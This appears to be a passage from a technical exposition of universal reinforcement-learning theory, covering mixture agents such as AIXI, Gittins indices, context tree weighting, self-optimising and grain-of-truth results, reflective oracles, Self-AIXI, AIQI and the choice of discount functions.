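
The agent plans by expectimax with ξ_M, so no other policy has a higher expected value under the mixture's weights. If M contains only the true environment μ, the result is AIμ. If M is the universal class and w_ν = 2^(-K(ν)), the result is AIXI, except that AIXI's weights sum to less than 1.

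The agent still learns by updating its posterior weights. But with a smaller class, it may be able to replace its whole history with a few numbers, and guarantees that fail for AIXI may hold.

### Passive environments

*Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) classifies environments by what the next percept can depend on. In a passive environment, the agent's actions never affect its observations, though they may affect its rewards. Predicting the movement of the planets is an example. The prior here is a set of weights over the possible laws that govern the observations.

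Suppose the agent guesses each observation and knows that a correct guess earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The value of guessing x is

ξ_M(next observation is x, given the past) + value of all later cycles

The second term is the same for every guess, because a guess changes neither the later observations nor what the agent learns from them. So the agent guesses the most probable observation, whatever its lifetime. It only has to track the posterior weights, which an ordinary program can do for a finite list of computable laws. For the class of all computable laws, the agent becomes Solomonoff's predictor, which no program can compute exactly.

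AIXI starts out uncertain whether its guesses have further consequences. This uncertainty can reduce its reward under the bad priors described earlier, which assign high probability to zero reward forever if the agent leaves a chosen policy. Leike and Hutter give the example of a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly. AIXI can stick to this policy and earn 1/3 per cycle, when random guessing would earn 1/2. If AIXI maximizes only the next reward, the possibility of zero reward later doesn't affect its choices, and it learns to predict.

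### Bandits and the Gittins index

In a bandit, the next percept depends only on the latest action. For example, a machine may have several arms, each of which pays 1 with a fixed but unknown probability and otherwise pays 0. Under a simple prior, all payout rates between 0 and 1 are equally likely. There are uncountably many such rates, so an integral replaces the sum in ξ_M. Hutter states that most of his results still hold after this change, under mild conditions.

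If an arm has given a reward s times and no reward f times, the agent assigns probability (s + 1)/(s + f + 2) to a reward on the next pull. The planner therefore needs only two counts per arm. But with ten arms and up to 100 pulls in total, there are about 3 · 10^22 possible combinations of counts.

In 1979, John Gittins published a way around this for geometric discounting with factor γ and arms that the prior treats as independent. Each arm gets an index that depends only on that arm's own counts, and the optimal policy always pulls the arm with the highest index. Over 100 pulls, a single arm has only 5,151 possible pairs of counts, and a program can compute the index for each to any desired precision.

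The index is the fixed reward λ per cycle that would make the agent indifferent between two offers: λ forever, or a chance to try the arm first and switch to λ whenever it likes. Consider lever B from the earlier two-lever example, which always pays 1 with probability 0.3 and always pays 0 with probability 0.7. The agent would try it once and switch to λ if it failed, so

λ/(1 - γ) = 0.3 · 1/(1 - γ) + 0.7 · γλ/(1 - γ)

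which gives λ = 0.3/(1 - 0.7γ).

| γ | Index of lever B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 |

Lever A always pays 0.5, so its index is 0.5. The agent tries B if γ is 0.9 but not if γ is 0.5. B's expected immediate reward is 0.30, and the amount by which its index exceeds this is the value of being able to learn from it.

The method fails if the arms are related. If the agent knows that exactly one of ten arms gives reward, each failure on one arm makes the others more promising, so no arm's index can be computed from that arm alone. The method also fails in general for a fixed lifetime, where the value of learning falls as the end approaches.

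### Finite MDPs with unknown probabilities

In the next class, the agent sees the state of a finite MDP but doesn't know its transition probabilities. The usual prior is a Dirichlet distribution for each pair of a state and an action, which extends the prior on an arm's payout rate to more than two outcomes. In its simplest form, the agent predicts that action a in state s will lead to state s' with probability

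(n(s, a, s') + 1) / (n(s, a) + |S|)

Here n(s, a, s') is the number of times this transition has happened, n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken a in s, and |S| is the number of states. (Unknown rewards need counts of their own.)

The planner tracks the current state and all the transition counts. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 400 counts. Each imagined transition raises one count by 1, so the plan accounts for what the agent would learn along the way. Each combination of state and counts is a single state in a larger MDP with known transition probabilities. The agent never returns to the same state of this larger MDP, because the counts only grow.

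Hutter points out that a mixture of MDPs is not itself an MDP over the original states. The best policy may therefore act differently on two visits to the same state. For a finite lifetime, a program can compute this policy exactly, since every predicted probability is a fraction, but the search tree soon becomes too large to search. The Gittins index does not carry over to MDPs in general, because an action also determines where the agent will be next, so the planner can't assess each action on its own.

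### Context trees

Veness and colleagues use a class of environments in which the agent can predict each percept from the recent past without seeing a state. They encode actions and percepts as bits. A prediction suffix tree reads the latest bits backwards until it reaches a leaf, which holds the probability that the next bit is 1. For example, a tree might stop if the latest bit is 1 but read a second bit if it is 0. The class contains every tree up to a maximum depth D.

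The prior has two parts. A tree gets the weight 2^(-Γ), where Γ (unrelated to discounting) is its number of nodes minus its number of leaves at depth D. At each leaf, after a zeros and b ones, the predicted probability of a 1 is (b + 1/2)/(a + b + 1).

With D = 1 there are two trees, each with weight 1/2. One ignores the past, and the other looks at the latest bit. Suppose that the latest bit is 0 and the next four percept bits are 1, 0, 1, 0. The first tree gives them probability

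1/2 · 1/4 · 1/2 · 3/8 = 3/128

The second tree keeps separate counts for bits that follow a 0 and bits that follow a 1. Each pair of counts contributes a factor of 1/2 · 3/4 = 3/8, for a product of 9/64. Four bits therefore raise the second tree's weight from 1/2 to 6/7.

The number of trees grows very quickly, from 5 at D = 2 to 458,330 at D = 5. Context tree weighting, an algorithm from data compression, averages over all of them without listing them. It stores one number for each node n of the full tree:

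P_n = 1/2 · (probability if the tree stops at n) + 1/2 · P_{n0} · P_{n1}

where n0 and n1 are the two nodes below n. A new bit changes only the nodes on one path from the root to a leaf, so an update takes time proportional to D, compared with about 2^(2^D) for a direct sum. The agent reads action bits as context but doesn't learn to predict them.

This makes the mixture exactly computable for a large class. Expectimax still takes too much computation, so Veness and colleagues plan with ρUCT, the sampling method described earlier. Within each simulated future, the planner updates the mixture on the sampled percepts, so its value estimates still include the benefits of learning.

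Because the class has a fixed memory limit, it does not contain the vending machine without a light, whatever the value of D. After twenty presses of C that return nothing, the agent has to look back twenty-one cycles to know whether the machine was jammed, and each further such press adds another cycle.

### The self-optimising theorem

A policy is self-optimising for a class if, in every environment of the class, its average reward per cycle approaches the best possible average as the lifetime m grows. The policy may depend on m. In 2002 Hutter proved that if a class has such a policy, the mixture agent for that class is also self-optimising, for any choice of positive weights.

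The proof takes a self-optimising policy π and compares it with the mixture agent's policy, π_ξ:

w_μ (V*_μ - V^{π_ξ}_μ) ≤ Σ_ν w_ν (V*_ν - V^{π_ξ}_ν) ≤ Σ_ν w_ν (V*_ν - V^π_ν)

The first step adds terms for the other environments, none of which can be negative. The second step holds because the weighted sum of a policy's values is its value under the mixture, which π_ξ maximizes. Dividing by m gives the shortfall per cycle. For π, this shortfall goes to zero in each environment and never exceeds r_max, so its weighted average also goes to zero. The mixture agent's shortfall per cycle in μ is at most 1/w_μ times that average.

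The factor 1/w_μ can be very large. If π loses at most 0.001 per cycle in every environment and μ has weight 1/50, the mixture agent loses at most 0.05 per cycle in μ. But if μ has weight 2^(-300), the bound is uninformative unless π's loss is smaller than 2^(-300).

Legg uses a needle-in-a-haystack example to show that no general agent can avoid exponential losses of this kind. Only one of N buttons gives a reward, and specifying which one takes about log₂ N bits. With a million buttons, that is only 20 bits, yet an agent with no other information will press about 500,000 wrong buttons on average. A predictor that only observes can learn 20 bits with closer to 20 errors.

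The theorem for lifetimes compares a series of agents, each planning for a different lifetime m, so it doesn't describe one agent improving with age. Hutter therefore also proves a discounted version for a single policy, in which the value of the remaining rewards approaches the optimum with probability 1. The proof is similar but uses posterior weights, so Hutter has to rule out μ's posterior weight shrinking to zero. He shows that the ratio of ξ's probability for the history to μ's never rises on average, and hence settles at a finite value.

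This version requires more than its usual summary suggests. The comparison policies must be able to take over from histories the mixture agent produces and do nearly as well as possible from there. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class, but it doesn't meet this condition because its guarantee covers only the histories it produces itself, which include its own exploration.

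### Which classes qualify

The main example is the class of ergodic MDPs. Hutter calls an MDP ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. A self-optimising policy for this class acts at random for the first k of m cycles, estimates the transition probabilities from what it observed, and then follows the best policy for those estimates. Exploration reduces the average reward per cycle by about k/m, and the estimates are off by about 1/√k. Setting k = m^(2/3) makes both quantities about m^(-1/3). Over a million cycles, the agent would explore for 10,000, and each quantity would be about 1%, times a constant.

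That constant depends on the MDP and may be huge. For an MDP with 10 states, 4 actions and a smallest transition probability of 0.1, the proof's lower bound on the chance of reaching a given state within nine random steps is (0.1/4)^9, or about 4 · 10^(-15).

In the discounted version, the agent must also look further and further ahead over time. Hutter's condition is that γ_{t+1}/γ_t approaches 1, which holds for γ_t = 1/t² but not for geometric discounting. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.9, if lever A gives a reward of 0.85 and lever B has a Gittins index of 0.81, A's reward always exceeds B's index, so the agent never tries B, even if B would always give a reward of 1.

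Legg arranges the common classes into a taxonomy and works out which of them have self-optimising policies.

| Class | What the next percept depends on | Is there a self-optimising policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli schemes, such as repeated dice rolls | Nothing in the history | Yes, because actions make no difference |
| Bandits | The latest action | Yes |
| Ergodic MDPs | The latest observation and action | Yes |
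| Ergodic nth-order MDPs | The last n observations and actions | Yes, if one treats the last n cycles as a state |
| Classification tasks | The latest example and the agent's guess | Yes |
| Repeated games of fixed length | The current game only | Yes, if one treats each game as a single pull of a bandit |
| All MDPs | The latest observation and action | No, because of traps |
| POMDPs | A hidden state | Only for some subclasses |

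Legg's argument for repeated games treats each fixed sequence of moves as one arm of a bandit. This doesn't work, because an agent that fixes its moves in advance can't respond to its opponent, as in the earlier coin game. The argument works if each arm is instead a complete strategy for one game, and the number of arms is still finite.

### Heaven and hell

An agent faces two unmarked doors. One leads to heaven, with a reward of 1 in every later cycle, and the other to hell, with a reward of 0 forever. The agent can't go back. Legg takes this example from Hutter's book and adds a second environment in which the doors are swapped.

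A policy that opens the left door with probability p earns a share p of the best possible reward in one environment and 1 - p in the other, so it loses half or more of that reward in at least one of them. Better learning can't help, because the agent gets the evidence only after it has chosen. Legg concludes that this isn't a design flaw in the mixture agent, because every general agent has the same problem.

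Both environments have short programs, so the universal class contains them and therefore has no self-optimising policy. The theorem on average reward thus gives AIXI no guarantee. Choosing the wrong door would not by itself rule out the discounted version, because an agent in hell is already earning the most it still can. But that version does not apply either. If its condition held for the universal class, AIXI would become optimal in every computable environment, and Orseau's result from an earlier section shows that it does not.

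### Pareto optimality

Hutter also proved that, for every class of environments, the mixture agent is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy has at least the same value in every environment and a higher value in at least one. Such a policy would have a higher value under the mixture, which is impossible because the mixture agent already maximizes that value.

Pareto optimality is a weak requirement. In the heaven-and-hell pair, always choosing the left door and always choosing the right door are both Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the universal class. If another policy acts differently after some history, the class contains an environment that reproduces this history and then gives reward 1 forever for the original policy's action and 0 forever for any other.

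Hutter's stronger notion, balanced Pareto optimality, requires that no other policy's weighted gains over the mixture agent in some environments exceed its weighted losses in others. This excludes most policies, but only relative to the chosen weights, because an agent with different weights meets the same condition under its own weights.

### Widening the class

A wider class is more likely to contain the true environment, so the designer needs to know less in advance. An agent that assumes a bandit would estimate one payout rate for each button of the vending machine and never learn to press C after a jam. A context-tree agent could learn this in most situations, and AIXI's class contains the machine itself. (Even that class omits some environments that contain the agent, which the next section takes up.)

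The wider class is also harder to use. A bandit agent may need to store only two counts per arm, while no program can compute AIXI's mixture. Adding an environment also reduces the weights of the others, which raises the factor 1/w_μ in the theorem.

Widening the class can also make the agent behave worse in environments that the smaller class already contained. Leike and Hutter show that a bad prior can keep AIXI on any bandit arm with a positive expected reward, or in any MDP loop that provides some reward. A mixture agent restricted to ergodic MDPs, with a horizon that keeps growing, would eventually find something better.

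One added environment can be enough. In the two-lever example, the agent tries B if it lives for at least three cycles. Now add a third environment, with weight w, in which pulling B ends all reward, and scale down the other two weights to make room. Trying B first is then worth

(1 - w) · (0.65m - 0.35)

compared with 0.5m for always pulling A. If w is at least 3/13, or about 23%, the agent never tries B, however long it lives and even if the true environment is the harmless bandit in which B always pays 1.

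## Mixtures that cover the agent's own behaviour

AIXI's mixture ξ assigns no probability to the agent's own actions, and AIXI itself is outside the class of environments that ξ averages over. Neither fact matters much while the agent is the only one of its kind. But if two AIXI agents play a game, each agent's environment contains the other. If that environment has no weight in ξ, the earlier bound on prediction errors, ln(1/w_μ), is infinite.

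Several newer agents use a different mixture from AIXI's. Some have a class wide enough to contain agents like themselves, and some predict their own actions or future reward.

### The grain-of-truth condition

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players who repeat the same game forever. They proved that the players end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only their own policy, if each player's prior gives positive weight to the policies the others actually use. They called this positive weight a grain of truth. For a single agent, the condition is that w_μ > 0, where μ is the actual environment, including any other agents in it.

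The condition becomes circular when the other players are Bayesian too. A class P of policies then has to contain the best responses to mixtures over P itself.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a player a higher reward, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Let π_t be the policy that cooperates until round t or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. A player who expects the opponent to follow one of these policies should cooperate until a defection looks imminent and then defect forever. This response is also one of the policies π_t, so the class contains a best response to its own members.

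If tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added to the class, the class no longer covers the agent's own behaviour. A player who suspects tit-for-tat may want to cooperate once after a spell of defection, to see whether cooperation resumes, and no policy in the class does this unprompted. Leike and colleagues call this typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers. Before their paper, only toy classes were known to cover the agent's own behaviour.

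### Reflective oracles

Their solution uses a reflective oracle, a device from *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015). An oracle is a black box that programs can query. A reflective oracle takes a program T, an input x and a fraction p. It returns 1 if T outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p, and 0 if the probability is less than p. T may toss coins and query the same oracle, even about T itself.

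The oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly p, which prevents a contradiction when T acts against the oracle's answers. Suppose T queries whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is 1 and 1 if the answer is 0. If the oracle always answers 1, T always outputs 0, so the answer is wrong. Always answering 0 fails in the same way. The answers are consistent only if the oracle answers 1 with probability 1/2, which makes T output 1 with probability 1/2 as well.

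Some programs run forever without output, so in the ordinary theory their output probabilities sum to less than 1. The oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs, so every program yields a complete distribution. This gets around the earlier diagonal argument against listing such environments, because one can list the programs. An environment built to contradict the mixture's predictions would be in the same position as T, and the oracle's random answers would make it random too.

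The oracle also lets the agent plan without having to detect ties. To compare actions A and B, with values between 0 and 1, the agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

1/2 · (1 + V(A) - V(B))

and asks whether this exceeds 1/2. Values of 0.7 and 0.5 give 0.6, so the oracle answers 1 and the agent takes A. If the values are equal, the oracle may give either answer, and either action is optimal.

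An agent that plans this way is itself a program with access to the oracle, so the class contains it. Leike concludes that a Bayesian agent over this class has a grain of truth even when its environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power. The agent still takes its actions as inputs, as AIXI does, and differs from AIXI only in the class it uses.

The first existence proof gave no way to construct such an oracle. Leike and colleagues showed that one is limit computable, as AIμ is. Their algorithm considers the first k questions, with answer probabilities rounded to multiples of 2^(-k). It runs the programs the questions are about for k steps, discards any set of answers that their outputs contradict, and tries to extend the rest to k + 1 questions. Their construction covers programs that output bits. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known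 Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends it to any finite sets of actions and percepts. According to Wyeth and Hutter, this makes the oracle-based agent easier to approximate than anyone has shown AIXI to be.

### Games between equals

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ, so a predictable player can be exploited. Bayesian players seem badly suited to this game, because they have a reason to randomise only when both actions have exactly the same value.

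Wyeth and colleagues nevertheless prove that Bayesian players over the reflective-oracle class eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium if they know the game, repeat it forever and see each other's moves. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing each side about half the time. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers to tied comparisons.

Older theorems had suggested that no such class could exist. One, by John Nachbar, assumes among other things that for every randomised policy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic policy that only takes actions to which the randomised one gives at least some fixed positive probability. The reflective-oracle class violates this assumption because it contains a policy that in cycle t queries the oracle about what the tth program would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in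 the class therefore eventually takes an action to which this policy gives probability zero.

If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth is not enough, because a Bayes-optimal agent may still avoid exploring if it expects a trap. Leike and colleagues proved that when the players use Thompson sampling in any computable game, the probability that each player is within ε of a best response tends to 1. Wyeth and colleagues say that the 2016 paper did not fully prove the result for known games, and they supply that proof.

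All the players have to consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this requirement hard to justify for separate agents in the real world, but more natural for one agent predicting both itself and its environment.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

The most direct way to include the agent's behaviour is to apply Solomonoff's predictor to the whole history of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It plans by expectimax, using the predictor's probability for each percept given the history and the latest action, so its own actions count as evidence.

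As described earlier, this predictor can fail to learn that each percept repeats the agent's action if an adversary chooses the actions, so the joint mixture doesn't always assign percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that ξ does. AIXI's prediction guarantees depend on an inequality of this kind, so they don't carry over to the joint mixture. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that the reverse inequality fails too, which would mean that each mixture sometimes predicts far better than the other.

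Part of the problem is that the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol can sum to less than 1. If they are rescaled to always sum to 1, the predictor learns every deterministic environment in the class, whatever actions the agent takes. Whether it also learns random environments is an open question.

Reflective oracles remove the problem by putting the agent's behaviour inside the class. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, shows that a joint mixture over oracle programs then agrees, up to a constant factor, with a mixture over policies multiplied by a mixture over environments. The failure therefore comes from using a class that can't describe how the agent chooses its actions, not from having the agent predict them.

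### Self-AIXI

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, keep the two mixtures separate. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has the usual ξ over environments and a second mixture ζ over a class P of policies:

ζ(a_t | h_{<t}) = Σ_{π in P} ω(π | h_{<t}) · π(a_t | h_{<t})

Here ω(π | h_{<t}) is the posterior weight of policy π, which rises when π predicts the agent's actions well. To evaluate an action, the agent calculates the expected discounted reward if it takes that action now and ζ chooses all the later ones. It then takes the best:

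a_t = argmax_a Q^ζ_ξ(h_{<t}, a)

This formula takes one maximum, whereas expectimax takes one in every future cycle. The best action is worth at least as much as the average action under ζ, so each choice can improve on what ζ predicted. The choice then becomes data for ζ, which learns to predict the improved behaviour.

Catt and colleagues designed Self-AIXI as a model of programs like MuZero, which plays board games and video games. MuZero trains a policy to predict the results of its own search, so that earlier planning makes later planning easier. AIXI, by contrast, starts its search from scratch in every cycle. In their experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

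The main theorem compares the values of AIXI and Self-AIXI under the mixture ξ. Under two assumptions, the expected gap between these values shrinks to zero on the histories that Self-AIXI generates in any environment in the class.

One condition is that P contains Self-AIXI's own policy, so that the agent has a grain of truth about itself. Catt and colleagues left open which interesting policy classes satisfy this condition. Wyeth and colleagues show that the class of reflective-oracle policies does.

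The other condition, which the paper calls "sensible off-policy", limits how much worse the agent may do after actions it doesn't take. Its expected shortfall from the optimum after the worst available action must be less than 1/γ times its expected shortfall on the path it follows. With γ = 0.9, the first shortfall must be less than about 11% larger than the second. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds outside exotic cases. Wyeth objects that the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion", and the example at the end of this section supports the objection.

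Kim and Lee replace this condition with exploration. Their version of Self-AIXI takes a random action with a small probability τ in every cycle. This gives the agent a guarantee that AIXI lacks. If P contains the resulting policy, then with probability 1 the agent's value eventually stays within ε of the best possible in the true environment, where ε depends on τ.

### AIQI

Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, has no model of the environment. Its mixture ranges over return-predictors, which take a history and an action and give a probability for each possible return. The return is the discounted reward over the next H cycles, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and rounded down to a multiple of 1/M. AIQI takes the action with the highest expected return, except that with probability τ it acts at random.

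The return for cycle t depends on rewards up to cycle t + H - 1, so the agent can't score its latest predictions and learn from them until those rewards arrive. Kim and Lee solve this by using N separate mixtures, with N at least H. Each mixture predicts the return only every Nth cycle, by which time the return it last predicted is known.

The grain-of-truth condition here is that every mixture contains the true distribution of returns, given how AIQI itself behaves. Reflective oracles again provide a suitable class. Under this condition, Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's value eventually stays within ε of the best possible, with probability 1, in every environment of the class. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, their theorem allows these settings:

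| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of a random action, τ | 1 in 1,000 |
| Steps between 0 and 1 for rounding returns, M | 1,000 |
| Cycles of reward in a return, H | 66 |
| Number of mixtures, N | 104 |

AIQI's guarantee allows the same disasters as the guarantee for Thompson sampling. In the earlier example, where pulling lever B might end all reward, AIQI with these settings pulls B at random about once every 2,000 cycles. It still counts as optimal if doing so ends all reward.

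AIQI is also worse than AIXI at learning from someone else's experience. If another policy generated the history, AIQI learns the value of its actions assuming that policy continues. Kim and Lee construct a case in which AIXI would become optimal from such a history, but AIQI would not come within ε of optimal. AIXI can reuse the data because it can use a model of the environment to evaluate any policy.

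### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) returns to joint prediction and applies it to several agents. Its hypotheses are "universes", each describing the agent's behaviour together with everything around it. The mixture includes all computable universes and gives more weight to simpler ones, with reflective oracles used to secure the grain of truth. The agent can choose actions either by planning ahead or by improving on its self-prediction.

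Under this prior, an agent's actions are evidence about other agents. One program that runs twice takes fewer bits to describe than two unrelated programs, so universes with similar agents get more weight. An agent that sees itself cooperate therefore raises its estimate that a similar agent will cooperate.

Suppose two copies of an agent play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, without communicating. Mutual cooperation pays each 3 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. If the agent thinks its copy will make the same choice as itself with probability p, the two actions are worth

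cooperate: 3p

defect: 1 · p + 5 · (1 - p) = 5 - 4p

Cooperating is better when p is above 5/7. An agent that treats its copy's move as independent of its own always defects, because defecting gives a higher reward whichever move the copy makes. Philosophers call reasoning from p evidential decision theory and treating the moves as independent causal decision theory, and they disagree about which is rational.

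The paper proves that its agents converge to what it calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs. Those beliefs may still be wrong about the results of actions the agent never takes. For example, an agent that always cooperates never learns whether its partner would respond to a defection by defecting or keep cooperating.

### Sink or swim

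Wyeth uses a small example to show how one-step improvement can go wrong. An agent on an island can stay for a reward of 0.4 or jump into the water for a reward of 0. If it jumps, it can swim to a better island for a reward of 1 or sink for a reward of 0. (The numbers are added for illustration.) The agent knows these rules and plays the game repeatedly, starting afresh each time.

Suppose ζ contains two policies that differ only in how they act in the water. One swims with probability 0.9 and has weight 1/4, and the other swims with probability 0.1 and has weight 3/4. Their weighted average gives swimming a probability of 1/4 · 0.9 + 3/4 · 0.1 = 0.3.

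| Method | Value of jumping | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expectimax | max(1, 0) = 1 | Jump |
| One-step improvement on ζ | 0.3 · 1 + 0.7 · 0 = 0.3 | Stay |
| The same, after one successful swim | 0.7 · 1 + 0.3 · 0 = 0.7 | Jump |

The one-step agent would swim if it were in the water, since swimming is worth 1 and sinking 0. But it stays on the island, and staying doesn't change the weights because both policies predict it equally well. The "sensible off-policy" condition rules out this outcome by assuming, in effect, that the agent already knows it would swim.

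Kim and Lee's random actions would eventually make the agent jump. One swim then raises the weight of the first policy to 3/4 and the predicted chance of swimming to 0.7, as in the last row. But the random actions would also make the agent sink now and then.

If ζ predicted the agent's behaviour perfectly, one-step improvement would give the same answer as expectimax. Wyeth tried to prove that nearly perfect self-prediction is enough in deterministic environments, but has since marked the proof as broken.

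Expectimax avoids the problem by assuming that the agent will carry out its plan, but agents don't always do so. Wyeth describes a cleaning robot at a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. Suppose that the water has a similar effect, so that the agent swims only 30% of the time whatever it intends, and the history records what it actually did. Expectimax still values jumping at 1, because the agent learns from each failure only that sinking gives no reward, which it already knew. It keeps jumping, for an average reward of 0.3, while the one-step agent correctly predicts that it would probably sink and gets 0.4 by staying.

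## Horizons, discount functions and the existence of a best policy

Every agent described so far adds up rewards over a stretch of future cycles that someone has to choose. Hutter regards this choice as the only significant arbitrary element in AIXI. It amounts to a preference about time, which neither the universal mixture nor the agent's experience determines.

Suppose an agent knows its environment and must choose once between a reward of 1 now, with nothing afterwards, and a reward of 0.1 in every cycle from now on. Over a lifetime of m cycles, the second option is worth 0.1m, so the first is better if m is below 10 and the second is better if m is above 10. Percepts may correct an agent's wrong belief about its environment, but they cannot show that it is counting too few cycles.

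A discount function generalises the lifetime by giving the reward in cycle t a weight γ_t. The value of a policy is then

V^π_ν(h_{<t}) = (1/Γ_t) · E[γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + ...], where Γ_t = γ_t + γ_{t+1} + ...

Dividing by Γ_t keeps the value between 0 and 1 if the rewards are in that range, and it doesn't change which action is best. A fixed lifetime is the special case where the weight is 1 up to cycle m and 0 afterwards.

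### The effective horizon

An agent with weights that never reach zero has no last cycle, but distant rewards soon stop affecting its choices. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, measures how soon by the smallest number of cycles h for which

Γ_{t+h} ≤ 1/2 · Γ_t

so that at least half of the remaining weight falls within the next h cycles.

For geometric weights, γ_t = γ^t, the ratio Γ_{t+h}/Γ_t is γ^h, regardless of the agent's age. It falls to 1/2 at h = ln 2 / ln(1/γ), which is about 69 cycles for γ = 0.99. With the same γ, the next 230 cycles carry 90% of the remaining weight, and the next 459 carry 99%. An agent that plans 459 cycles ahead and ignores later rewards therefore misjudges the value of any policy by at most 0.01.

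For weights close to t^(-2), the calculation is easiest with γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)). This equals 1/t - 1/(t+1), so the terms of the sum cancel in pairs and Γ_t = 1/t. The ratio Γ_{t+h}/Γ_t is t/(t+h), which falls to 1/2 at h = t, so the effective horizon equals the agent's age.

| Discount function | Weight of cycle t | Effective horizon at cycle t |
|---|---|---|
| Known lifetime | 1 up to cycle m, then 0 | Half of the remaining cycles |
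| Geometric | γ^t, with γ below 1 | ln 2 / ln(1/γ), constant |
| Power | t^(-α), with α above 1 | About (2^(1/(α-1)) - 1) · t |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(t ln² t) | About t² |
| Universal | 2^(-K(t)) | Grows faster than any computable function |
| None | 1 | Infinite |

### Known lifetime

A fixed lifetime m is the obvious choice when people know how long the agent will run, but they usually don't, because they will run a system for longer if its outputs are good. Rewards in all cycles up to m also count equally, so the agent will delay a good result until the very end for any gain, however small. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, add that a fixed lifetime rules out asymptotic analysis, meaning theorems about the agent's long-run behavior.

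In 2003 Hutter considered setting m to a number that is enormous but simple to describe, such as 2^(2^16), which has 19,729 digits.

### Geometric weights

Geometric weights suit an agent that survives each cycle with probability γ, since its expected total reward is then the geometrically discounted sum. They are also the most common choice in practice. They keep the agent's plans stable, as the next section explains.

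Geometric discounting, however, introduces a new arbitrary time scale of about 1/(1 - γ) cycles. In the opening example, the agent takes the stream if γ is above 0.9 and the lump if γ is below it. Even at γ = 0.99, it prefers a reward of 0.01 now to a reward of 1 in 460 cycles. Hutter points out that for every effective horizon there is a task that needs a longer one; five moves, for example, are enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Because its horizon is constant, a geometric agent can also stay with an inferior bandit arm forever, as an earlier section showed.

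### Power weights

Power weights need no fixed time scale, because the horizon is a multiple of the agent's age. The exponent α sets this multiple, which is about 0.4 for α = 3, 1 for α = 2 and 1,023 for α = 1.1. Hutter finds a multiple near 1 natural, remarking that people aged k years seldom plan more than k years ahead. Someone still has to choose α, although it sets a ratio rather than a length of time.

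With weights 1/(t(t+1)), the agent is very short-sighted in its early cycles. The current cycle holds a share 1/(t+1) of the remaining weight, so the lump is worth 1/(t+1) and the stream 0.1. The agent takes the lump if the choice comes before cycle 9 and the stream if it comes after. This is awkward if early mistakes can be permanent, because the agent gives the distant future the least weight when it knows least about its environment. Starting the cycle count at 1,000 would help, but that would reintroduce a hand-picked time scale into the definition.

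### Universal weights

In the weight 2^(-K(t)), K(t) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number t. These weights have a finite sum because no program is a prefix of another.

The weights fall very unevenly. Most numbers between 2^99 and 2^100 have no description much shorter than 100 bits, so most cycles in that range have weights of about 2^(-100) or less. The number 2^(2^16) is much larger but has a short description. On any reasonably simple universal machine, the agent therefore gives more weight to its reward in that cycle than to its reward in most of the cycles between 2^99 and 2^100.

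Universal weights give the largest horizon for which the reward sum is sure to be finite and a program can approximate it from below. Hutter favoured them in 2003 because a designer who wants a less far-sighted agent can scale down the later rewards. If the weights fall too fast, however, the designer can't keep scaling up the later rewards to compensate, because rewards have a maximum. The drawbacks of universal weights are that they depend on the universal machine and that no program can compute them exactly.

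Hutter once felt "uncomfortable" with limiting the horizon to a multiple of the agent's age, as power weights do, but three years later he recommended the power weights 1/t².

### Why an infinite horizon can leave no best policy

If every cycle has the same weight and the agent lives forever, the sum of rewards may be infinite. There may also be no best policy even when the sum is bounded. Wyeth and Hutter describe such an environment, in which the total is never more than 1.

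The agent has a button. If it first presses the button in cycle t, it gets a reward of 1 - 1/t. All other rewards are 0. It gets 0.5 for first pressing in cycle 2, 0.9 in cycle 10 and 0.999 in cycle 1,000. Waiting one more cycle before pressing always gives a higher reward, but never pressing gives 0. Randomising doesn't help, because an average of numbers below 1 is also below 1. Policies can get as close to 1 as one likes, but none reaches it, so there is no best policy.

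Hutter shows that defining the immortal agent as a limit of mortal ones always yields an action, but the resulting policy can be bad. For each lifetime m, expectimax selects an action in the current cycle. Because there are only finitely many actions, at least one is selected for infinitely many lifetimes, and the immortal agent can take that one. In the button environment, an agent with lifetime m presses in cycle m, so all agents with lifetimes beyond the current cycle wait. The immortal agent therefore waits in every cycle and gets 0, the worst possible total.

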